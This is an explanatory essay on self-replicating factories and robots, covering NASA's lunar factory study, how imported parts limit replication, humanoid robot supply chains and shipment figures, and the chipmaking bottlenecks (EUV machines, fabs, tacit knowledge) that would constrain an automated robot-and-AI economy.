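The solar canopy would supply a nominal 1.7 megawatts, while estimates of the factory's needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The same report includes a second design for a factory that might need gigawatts, with a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres. The two designs are for different kinds of factory, but the large gap between them suggests how rough the figures are.

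The team wanted the factory to run itself. It judged that the vision and reasoning the mining robots needed were beyond the technology of 1980, and it kept the option of having people operate the machines from Earth. AI has improved a lot since then, so information closure is probably much closer than parts closure.

#### Replication time and imports

The one-year replication time is a working year, which the team's growth table equates with two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar night. After ten working years, ordinary doubling gives 512 factories with a combined output of 51,200 tons a year. The report's higher figure, a million tons a year after ten years, assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one.

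The design goal was to import nothing, but the team concluded that it might be cheaper to accept 90–95% closure and bring the remaining 5–10% from Earth.

### What imports do to growth

Suppose a 100-ton seed factory has 96% closure, so each copy needs 4 tons of imported parts, and the number of factories doubles every year. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, and the 1,023 copies have required 4,092 tons of imports. About half of that, 2,048 tons, has to arrive in the tenth year.

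Now suppose that rockets can deliver only 40 tons a year. The factories double normally for four years, until there are 16, and after that they can complete only ten copies a year between them. If M is the mass of a factory, c its closure and I the mass of imports that arrive each year, the number of factories from that point on is

N(t) = N₀ + I·t ÷ ((1 − c)·M).

This is a straight line, and it would take another 101 years to reach 1,024 factories.

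| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for 1,023 copies | Years to reach 1,024 factories with 40 tons of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 257 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 105 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 30 |
| 100% | none | none | 10 |

Raising the share of itself that a factory makes from 96% to 99% saves only 3 tons of imports per copy, but it cuts the time by 75 years. The supply of imports could also grow. If it grew by 20% a year, the number of factories would eventually grow by about 20% a year, however quickly they could otherwise copy themselves. The same is true on Earth, where the imports would come from other factories instead of arriving by rocket.

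Light imports are easy to stockpile. If chips were the only import and each factory needed 40 kg of them, one 40-ton delivery would be enough for 1,000 copies. Growth could be very fast until the stockpile ran out.

Designs with low closure can also start smaller and copy themselves sooner. The lunar installation in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) would weigh 37 tons. In 90 days, its machine shop would build a second machine shop, chemical plant and mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher for throwing material off the Moon). The six-ton chemical plant would supply this work by extracting 24 tons of oxygen, 12 of silicon, 8 of aluminium and 3 of iron from 60 tons of material. The machine shop could make a lot of metal structure from these elements, but not computers.

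Closure can also rise as the system grows. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with equipment that cannot fully replicate itself and that people operate from Earth. Over about 20 years, the growing industry would take over more of its own manufacturing until it reached full closure. A simple model suggests that landing as little as 12 tons on the Moon could be enough. The industry would end up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. This range is so wide that the model is more useful for planning a strategy than for forecasting the outcome.

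### What people have built

The NASA team proposed developing replicating machines in steps. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, copy its program into the new robot and switch it on. The new robot would then have to do the same, to prove it had inherited the ability. Later, the robot would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it would have to make the parts and the machines that make them. At the last step, it would receive only ores and soil. Nearly all the replicating machines people have built since are still at the first step, and some do not complete it.

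The earliest known physical demonstration predates NASA's study. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, cut blocks in two shapes, A and B, from plywood or a hard rubber called vulcanite. According to Freitas and Merkle, loose blocks did not join together when the Penroses shook them on a track. If the Penroses added a pair that was already hooked together, either AB or BA, collisions made the loose blocks hook up into pairs of the same kind. The pair was copying one bit of information, the order of its blocks. Lionel Penrose later designed a more elaborate version, in which a double unit picked up two more units and then split into two doubles. In every case a person had made the blocks, and shaking provided all the movement.

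*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of motorised cubes, from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Each cube is about 10 cm across and contains a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). A stack of four cubes bends over and sets its top cube down on the table. It then collects more cubes from feeding stations and adds them to the new stack, which helps by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the process takes two and a half minutes. People put the new cubes in the feeding stations, and the table supplies the electricity.

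The robots assemble themselves but make none of their parts, so their parts closure is zero. If they could keep doubling every two and a half minutes, one robot would become 1,024 in 25 minutes, but somebody would have to supply 4,092 more cubes, each with its own motor and program. The time per copy therefore gives almost no idea of how fast such robots could multiply. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) makes the same point about ready-made parts and adds that a useful replicator would need very sophisticated manufacturing.

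In the same year, engineers at MIT studied how machines could replicate without parts waiting at a feeding station. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes their robotic blocks, which could replicate from other blocks that arrived at random, though these blocks too were ready-made. MIT researchers have since developed robots that build lattices out of small, identical units and are themselves made largely of such units. The researchers eventually want these robots to build more robots when a job needs them, but the units are supplied from outside.

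In 2021, an American team reported that xenobots, which are clusters of living frog cells, can replicate. As they swim around a dish, they push loose cells into piles, and some of the piles develop into new swimming clusters within days. The researchers have to supply the loose cells, and the process stops after a few generations. The xenobots gather these cells but don't make them, and each cell is already a complete living system with its own metabolism and DNA.

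Columbia University's "robot metabolism", from 2025, is closer to growth and repair than to copying. Its robots are made of bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at the ends. The robots can join into larger shapes and add bars that they find nearby or take from other robots. The researchers compare this to how animals reuse material from food, but animals break food down into simple molecules, while these robots reuse whole modules with the motors and electronics already inside. The budding robots of 2026 also started from complete modules, and a person steered the parent.

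The RepRap project, which began in 2005, is the main exception because its 3D printer makes parts from raw feedstock. IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines* reports that the printer produces a substantial fraction of its own components. These are mainly plastic pieces printed from purchased filament. A person buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembles the new printer by hand. The Cornell cubes do their own assembly but make none of their parts. A robot that could assemble printed parts into another printer would combine the two abilities, but someone would still need to supply the motors and chips.

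## What it takes to build a humanoid robot today

RepRap's users still have to buy their motors, and a humanoid robot contains dozens of them. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, so in principle it could take over factory jobs that people do now, including those in a robot factory. Companies shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. At least one company already uses robots on its own production line, but the parts still come from a long chain of suppliers.

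### The parts

A humanoid usually has between 20 and 50 powered joints, depending mainly on how many are in its hands. In a typical joint, an electric motor spins quickly but with little torque (turning force), and gears trade the speed for torque. If the gears have a ratio of G and pass on a fraction η of the motor's power, then

joint torque = η × G × motor torque,

and the joint turns at 1/G of the motor's speed. With a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 80%, a motor that produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 revolutions per minute can turn a shoulder with 80 newton-metres at 30 revolutions per minute. Holding a 10 kg box 0.6 m in front of the shoulder takes about 59 newton-metres, plus whatever the arm needs to hold itself up.

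Some designers instead use a roller screw where a leg needs a straight push. Threaded rollers between a screw and a nut convert the motor's rotation into straight-line motion. Roller screws carry heavy loads for their size, but their threads need very accurate grinding.

| Part | What it does | What its makers need |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actuators | move the limbs | motors, gears or roller screws, bearings, chips |
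| Hands | grip and handle objects | very small actuators, touch sensors |
| Other sensors | track the surroundings and the robot's own balance | cameras, motion sensors, sometimes laser scanners |
| Battery | powers the robot, often for only a few hours | lithium, graphite, copper, aluminium |
| Frame | carries the load | mostly aluminium and plastics |
| Onboard computer | runs the control software | processors and memory |

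Holding all this together takes more than 2,000 screws, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

Hands are especially difficult to build because they need many actuators in very little space. Electric actuators work poorly at small sizes, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains, and a very small motor turns much of its electricity into heat instead of movement.

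### From a shoulder joint to the mine

The gears in a shoulder joint start as iron ore. A steelworks smelts the ore with coking coal and adds small amounts of metals such as chromium, which come from other mines. A forge shapes the steel into blanks, a gear-cutting machine forms the teeth, a furnace hardens them, and a grinding machine grinds them to their final size. Bearings are made in much the same way, and the grinding machine itself needs precision bearings.

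Most compact robot motors use magnets made of iron, boron and the rare-earth metal neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when the motor gets hot. The largest rare-earth mine is Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia. Its ore contains several rare earths that are chemically almost identical, so a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through long chains of tanks to separate them. Another plant turns the purified oxide into metal. A magnet maker then alloys the metal, grinds it to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field and bakes it solid.

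The motor also needs copper wire and thin sheets of silicon steel. The joint's electronics need chips, which have the longest supply chain of any part in the joint.

Robot companies can skip most of this by buying finished joint modules. Each module combines a motor, gears, an encoder that measures the joint's angle and a driver that controls the current. YOYO Technology plans to spend 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) on a plant in Wuxi, China, where 30 automated lines would make 3 million modules a year (Internet Info Agency, 2026). At 30 modules per robot, that would be enough for 100,000 humanoids, although some would go into other machines.

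According to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), more than half of the hundred most important suppliers of parts such as gears, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese. The head of a Chinese industry body says the country's manufacturers now make everything from key chips to complete robots. If he is right, China as a whole has high parts closure for humanoids, although an enormous number of people do the work. No robot company comes close to that level of closure on its own.

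### Prices and costs

The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells small personal robots from 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports revenue of 590.3 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* reports sales of 921 robots, an average of about $95,000 each, including the services.

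The average is much lower. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, figures from the market researcher IDC show it falling about 20%, from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. The mix of small and large robots probably affects the average more than manufacturing costs do, so this fall doesn't mean that robots cost 20% less to make. CGTN (2026) reports IDC's totals for the whole of 2025 as 18,000 robots and $440 million, an average of $24,400. If both sets of figures are right, the average fell to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and has since risen by half.

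YOYO's plans roughly indicate what the joints cost. The company expects annual revenue of 1.5 billion yuan from 3 million modules, or 500 yuan ($74) each. Thirty of them would cost about $2,200. That is three-quarters of the price of a PrimeBOT robot, which presumably has fewer or cheaper joints, but only 7% of the average humanoid's price. Large robots need stronger and more expensive modules, so joints probably make up a higher share of their price. The rest of the price has to cover the hands, battery, computer, assembly, testing, software development and any profit.

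### How many robots companies make

Market research firms' estimates for 2025 range from just over 13,000 humanoid robots (Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to 18,000 (IDC). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. Smart Analytics Global has the lowest, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and Counterpoint Research (2026) has a slightly higher one. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* breaks IDC's count down by maker. Two Chinese industry groups give much higher totals. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance's total. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest,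 from the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

| Who counted | Robots shipped, January–June 2026 | Whose robots | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 | – |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | worldwide | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 970 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | worldwide | 8,600 | 5,000 | 900 |
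| Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers | – | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | China | – | – | – |

AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers, account for most of the gap between the two lowest counts. Counterpoint counts about 2,400 more of their robots than Smart Analytics Global does, out of a total difference of about 2,900. IDC's total is higher than both, even though IDC counts fewer Unitree robots than either firm. The ten makers in Yeniçağ's list account for only about 17,300 of IDC's 25,000 robots, so the rest must come from other companies.

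UBTECH probably accounts for most of the jump to 40,000. It sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), but only 921 were full-size, which UBTECH defines as more than 160 cm tall and neither a toy nor remote-controlled (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, 2026). Counterpoint and IDC both give UBTECH fewer than 1,000 robots, so they evidently left out the other 15,202. Adding these brings Counterpoint's total to about 37,000 and IDC's to about 40,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the committee did not disclose how it counted, so this explanation is inferred from the numbers. The alliance's 30,000 may include some of the small robots but not all.

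There is also disagreement about whether wheeled robots count as humanoids. AgiBot's totals include a series with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, and El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree has complained about this for months. The distinction hardly matters for factory work, since the floor is flat. Totals also depend on whether a researcher counts robots when they leave the production line or when the customer accepts them. According to its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales.

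The counts agree much more closely on where the robots come from. Chinese makers shipped about 95% of the total according to IDC, and 97% according to Smart Analytics Global and the committee, up from 85–90% in 2025. Chinese customers bought 78% of the robots by IDC's count and more than 85% by Smart Analytics Global's. IDC counts a few dozen robots from Figure AI, the only non-Chinese company in Yeniçağ's list. New US rules generally stop foreign-made robots from getting the radio approval they need to be sold there, so Chinese makers may struggle to expand in the US.

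Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments, or about 2,800 robots in six months, while entertainment, research and training data collection account for more than 60%. Smart Analytics Global reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but commercial uses could include robots that companies rent out to dance.

Counterpoint expects humanoid robot shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global expects almost 60,000. China expects to produce more than 100,000, which is plausible only if the figure includes small robots.

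### UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou

UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, southern China, started production on 12 September 2026. The company says that it can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, one every ten minutes, and describes it as "robots building robots". Its statement, which Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports, gives the humanoids a fairly small part of the work:

- UBTECH's own Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 robots, which have wheels instead of legs, take goods off pallets, stack them, load them and move materials.
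- Robot arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables handle final assembly, and driverless vehicles bring the parts.
- Automated carts and forklifts connect the stages of production, and an automated warehouse stores up to 112 finished robots.
- Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of testing and then a lighting tunnel that shows up flaws in its surface.

According to Sözcü, people and specialised equipment still do much of the precision assembly, and the humanoids don't put together a whole robot on their own.

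Sözcü also stresses that the capacity is a design target. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so the two figures fit a factory that works one shift a day. Demand is a more immediate limit. According to its annual results, UBTECH could make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year by the end of 2025, but it sold 1,079 that year. Its target for the Walker S, its main factory model, is now 5,000 in 2026.

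The robots are also slow. MERICS's *UBTech* reports that in January 2026 UBTECH said its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker. At best, two of them could match one person, or one could by working twice the hours, but only on tasks the robot can do.

Robots were already making robots at Fanuc's plants in Japan before UBTECH added humanoids to the workforce in Liuzhou. UBTECH's humanoids mostly carry things, and people and forklifts could do that work if they all broke down. But the line would stop if suppliers stopped delivering motors or gears. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice president, says that mass-producing complex components at a competitive cost would be extremely difficult without the Chinese supply chain.

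### Why PrimeBOT's robots didn't double themselves

According to Global Times, PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th on 8 November, which looks like a doubling time of 14 days.

However, these are running totals from a factory. The company made 5,000 robots in 14 days, or about 357 a day. If it carries on at that rate, the total t days after the first announcement is

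N(t) = 5,000 + 357t.

The next doubling, to 20,000, takes 28 days, and the one after that takes 56. After a year at this rate, the company would have made about 135,000 robots, whereas a population that kept doubling every 14 days would reach 336 billion.

PrimeBOT's robots are for homes, shops and schools, so even the 10,000th does not help build the next one. The company could raise its output by adding lines, workers and suppliers, but that growth would come from investment in the factory rather than from the robots already built.

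### Bodies or control

Humanoids could be limited to carrying boxes because either their bodies or their software is inadequate. If the software is the limit, robots could take over production faster, because a better control model can be installed in every compatible robot within hours, while better hands have to be manufactured.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks control is a bigger obstacle than the body. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could sustain itself without people, she compares humanoids to self-driving cars, whose "brains" she thinks held them back more than their bodies did. On this view, the tens of thousands of humanoids that companies already make could become useful quite suddenly. Lee, who expects self-sufficient AI much later than Cotra does, replies that the bodies are not good enough (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need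 Humans?*).

#### Touch and dexterity

Lee's first objection is about hands. Picking up a fragile object without crushing it takes precise force, which dense touch sensors help human hands apply. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, according to an article in *Construction Physics* that Inference Magazine quotes, while one robot hand from Unitree has 94 sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could lift 9 kg and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, 4 kg. Those two robot hands are older designs, so the gap in strength may have narrowed.

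According to the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the stronger claim that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals behind human dexterity. If so, developers can't collect the right training data, and poor hardware is one cause of poor control. Collier also gives the usual reply that robots may not need human-like touch. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than human eyes in some ways, but compensate with radar and laser scanners.

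One way to separate the two explanations is to have a person control the robot remotely. The person supplies competent control, so anything the robot still can't do is probably due to its body, or to the delay and missing sense of touch in the remote link. A reader who replied to Inference Magazine argues that very capable AI would make all robotics at least as easy as remote control, since people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. The reader recalls a video, probably more than ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table. That is decent evidence that existing robot bodies can do more than existing software can make them do, but it shows little about factory assembly and nothing about how long the robot lasts.

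#### Durability and repair

The durability objection is harder to answer with better software. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out.

Having so many joints makes this worse. If a robot has n joints and each fails at random once every T hours on average, some joint fails every T/n hours on average. With 30 joints that last 5,000 working hours each, the robot breaks down about once a week if it works nonstop. To go a year between failures on average, it would need joints that last about 263,000 hours, or 30 years.

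Competent control would help somewhat, because a robot that moved more smoothly would wear out its gears more slowly, and robots could replace one another's joints. At YOYO's average price, 52 replacement joints a year would cost only about $3,900, so labour and lost working time might cost more than the parts. But a new robot needs only 30 joints, so robots this fragile would use more joints to keep one machine running for a year than to build another. Much of a replicating population's output would go to spare parts.

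#### Whether the robots need to be humanoid

Lee also doubts that humanoids are the right machines for most factory work. A simpler robot is often cheaper and more durable, and it can do 90% of a task if a person puts the parts beside it. UBTECH's practice in Liuzhou supports his view, because the company makes humanoids but still uses robot arms for assembly and forklifts for transport. This is an argument against humanoids more than against automation, although a person still has to do the last 10% of the task.

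Cotra and Lee agree more about robot hands than their forecasts suggest. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra says she wants to know more about the physical limits, including whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows; otherwise, engineers would still have to invent such a hand.

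ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on electronic skin that senses force and temperature, artificial muscles for fine finger movements, and magnetic drives that could replace gearboxes. Inference Magazine expects AI to speed up such research by suggesting materials and sensor layouts, but not to eliminate the need for physical testing. Researchers must still make each new skin or muscle and test whether it survives a month of hard use, because simulations are still an imperfect substitute.

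## Computer chips, which AI models and robots both need

Even a humanoid with better hands would need chips in its joints and onboard computer. The computer needs some of the most advanced chips on the market because a battery-powered robot has little power to spare. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst whom Dwarkesh Patel interviewed in March 2026, expects many robots to rely on data centres as well. A large model in the data centre would plan the task and identify objects, while a smaller one on the robot would control its movements. This should be cheaper because one data centre can serve many robots.

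Each new robot needs its own chips and perhaps a share of the chips in a data centre, so copying robots depends on chip factories, just as copying AI models does.

Dylan Patel warns that robots would take advanced chips away from data centres, though at first they would not take many. If each robot's computer drew 100 watts, to pick a figure for illustration, the computers in a million robots would draw 0.1 gigawatts, and those in a hundred million would draw 10 gigawatts. By comparison, Patel estimates that by 2030 the industry could make enough AI chips each year for 200 gigawatts of data centres, if it used its most advanced chipmaking machines for nothing else.

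### From quartz to data centre

Chips start as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace removes the oxygen, and a chemical plant removes nearly all the remaining impurities. Another plant melts the silicon and slowly draws out a single large crystal. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, thin discs usually 30 cm across.

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer in thousands of steps. Machines add a thin layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light onto it through a mask (a stencil of the circuit) and etch the pattern into the layer. This patterning with light is called lithography. A wafer of chips from the recent "3 nm" generation (a name, not a measurement) goes through lithography about 70 times. Around 20 of those passes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. Dust would ruin the circuits, so the fab replaces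 all its air every three seconds.

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Inside each one, a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times, and the tin gives off the ultraviolet light. Mirrors focus the light while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at up to nine times the force of gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. ASML builds and tests the machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months.

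After adding the last layer, the chipmaker tests the wafer and cuts it into separate chips. A packaging plant joins the processors to stacks of memory, and other factories build these packages into servers. A data centre supplies the servers with power, cooling and a network.

This chain makes closure in chips very hard to achieve. Dylan Patel recalls ASML saying that it has more than ten thousand suppliers, apparently counting its suppliers' own suppliers. EUV machines also contain chips from Taiwan, which has most of the fabs that use these machines.

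### What a fab costs and how long it takes

An advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb from the early chip industry, that cost doubles every four years.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, spent $101 billion on factories and equipment in the three years to 2025. On its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it planned to spend close to another $56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts".

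| What has to be built | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| AI data centre | less than a year, and as little as eight months |
| EUV machine | more than a year from order to delivery |
| Advanced fab | two to three years |
| Full output from a finished fab | one to two more years |
| First phase of ASML's new Dutch campus | from September 2026 to 2029 |

The slow stages are all in chipmaking. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips a few years ago, and then electricity did, but companies can expand packaging and electricity supply faster than they can build chip factories.

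### How fast the supply of lithography machines can grow

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. A gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin chips, by his estimate, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of memory. The 3 nm wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes, and the rest bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

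75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Making a gigawatt's worth of chips therefore takes about three and a half machines a full year.

In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% to that capacity in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), and still expected to fall short of demand in both years. Revenue figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) work out to about $270 million per machine.

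At 30% growth a year, ASML's output doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

The number of machines in use grows more slowly. Dylan Patel estimated it at 250–300 in early 2026. ASML's plans would add 260 by the end of 2028, so if the number was 275, it would take about three years to double.

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing much faster than that, at 2.6-fold a year. Some of the difference came from better chips, and some from fabs switching from phone and PC chips to AI chips. Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, so much less capacity is left to switch. However, CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML will upgrade machines that customers already own and sell faster models, so chip output can grow faster than the number of machines.

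One forecast of this limit has already been too low. In March, Dylan Patel thought ASML could make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively, because suppliers such as the mirror maker Zeiss would be slow to grow. Four months later, ASML was aiming for 110 a year by 2028, and its chief executive has since said that its suppliers are not limiting it.

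### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A company with enough money and machines still needs people who can run a chip factory. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but have not written down. Wang's *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* describes it as process knowledge that builds up in communities of engineers, and gives American chipmaking as an example.

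In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that because automating these tasks is profitable, companies will already have trained AI on them through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward when it succeeds. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

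Her first reply is the stronger one, because real AI systems could learn while the experts are still at work, whereas the staff in Lee's example vanish overnight. Lee questions whether companies would bother, since machines probably do most of the routine work in a fab already, and replacing the remaining people might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the profit would come mainly from opening more fabs. Lee agrees that this would be very profitable, but suspects that the scarce resource is the expertise itself.

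Relearning by trial and error in a fab would be slow even for a very capable AI. A wafer takes months to go through all the steps, and an early mistake may not show up until the final tests. An AI could run many experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

TSMC starts each new generation of chips in Taiwan, because the fabs have to work closely with its researchers, and takes the technology abroad later. In April 2026 Wei said that experience in Arizona had made the company much more confident about building there than a year earlier. Experienced staff on site can evidently pass on tacit knowledge in years rather than decades.

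Elon Musk's planned Terafab will test how much a newcomer to chipmaking can do. Musk wants it to process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Dylan Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), TSMC is considering working with the project, which would avoid that problem.

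### Would chips limit a replicating economy?

In 2026 a researcher named Binder posted a model of an economy in which robots and AI do all the work, and found that the economy could double in about a year. Some readers thought chips would prevent this. Binder disagreed, partly because chips make up a small share of the equipment such an economy needs.

He assumes that a server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. With its share of the data centre, the server costs about $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker. A $30,000 robot body that works around the clock replaces about four workers, so the bodies cost more than twice as much per worker as the compute.

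This depends heavily on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Binder uses an estimate of the brain's processing power, for which the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much compute as he assumes, the cost would be about $330,000 per worker, and chips would be by far the larger expense. Binder accepts that a very high requirement could slow growth, but he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

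He also argues that extra capacity can make up for long lead times. A fab that takes three to five years to reach full output must be large enough to meet demand at that point. If the economy doubles every year, demand will by then be 2³ = 8 to 2⁵ = 32 times today's level. Suppose, again for illustration, that working fabs make up 1% of the economy's capital. Working and unfinished fabs together could then tie up the equivalent of 8–32% of that capital, or less if builders spend the money gradually. An economy could probably manage 8%, but 32% would seriously slow growth, so even a small industry can have a large effect if its factories take long enough to build.

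One commenter replied that the outcome depends on whether a huge increase in spending can quickly expand such a complex industry. If it can't, chips might become the limit after about the fourth doubling instead of the first. Even a commenter who had long suspected that chips would be the main bottleneck thought they probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth.

Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that the industry categories in his data might be too broad to show the problem. A follow-up, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, gives each industry its own delay and finds almost the same growth rate. This addresses average delays, but official US statistics still group the most advanced chips with much simpler ones.

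The commenters' doubts fit the current state of the chip industry. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects TSMC's capital spending to rise from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028. The analyst also estimates that TSMC will want about 45 EUV machines in 2027 and get 38. Other factories can't easily fill the gap. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* identifies specialised hardware as a real obstacle to moving resources quickly between uses, and Dylan Patel notes that a processor fab can't quickly become a memory fab.

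More intelligence might not help much while people still do the physical work. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* supposes that AI completes engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster, and concludes that the output of EUV machines and their long delivery times would still limit fabs. But it leaves out humanoid robots. In Binder's economy, robots also build the machines and the factories that make them. ASML's 2.6-year doubling time is therefore good evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about a fully automated industry.

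### Older chips

Another of Binder's readers asked whether he meant the most advanced chips or chips in general, since older types should be much easier to make in large numbers. Most of the chips in a robot can be older types, including those that control its motors, read its sensors and manage its battery. Fabs make these older chips with cheaper lithography machines, which ASML produces in larger numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 standard EUV machines and 104 of the older kinds.

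TSMC is adding this kind of capacity in Japan for camera sensors and in Germany for cars and industry, both of which use parts like those in robots. But older chips compete with advanced ones for factory space. TSMC is closing two of its oldest fabs and will use the space to support advanced production, and it is converting some 28 nm lines to 3 nm, according to LaPedus's analyst.

AI models could run on older chips, but more slowly. Export controls prevent Chinese fabs from buying EUV machines, but these fabs already make 7 nm chips with ASML's older equipment. In raw arithmetic speed, Nvidia's 7 nm A100 is about a third as fast as its much newer B100. Dylan Patel thinks the gap in practice is far larger, because a large model runs on many chips at once and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. He cites two recent Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, which differ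 about 20-fold in speed on some models.

That example doesn't show much about older fabs, since Nvidia makes both generations with the same manufacturing process. The difference comes mostly from design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. He accepts that companies might turn to older fabs if they needed compute badly enough. They would have to pay for more chips and electricity to do the same work.

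### The memory shortage of 2026

One reader of Binder's post suggested that memory chips are a good guide to what happens when demand exceeds supply. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and had built no new fabs for several years. AI models then began to work through longer problems, which takes more memory for context. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026) reports that the price of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

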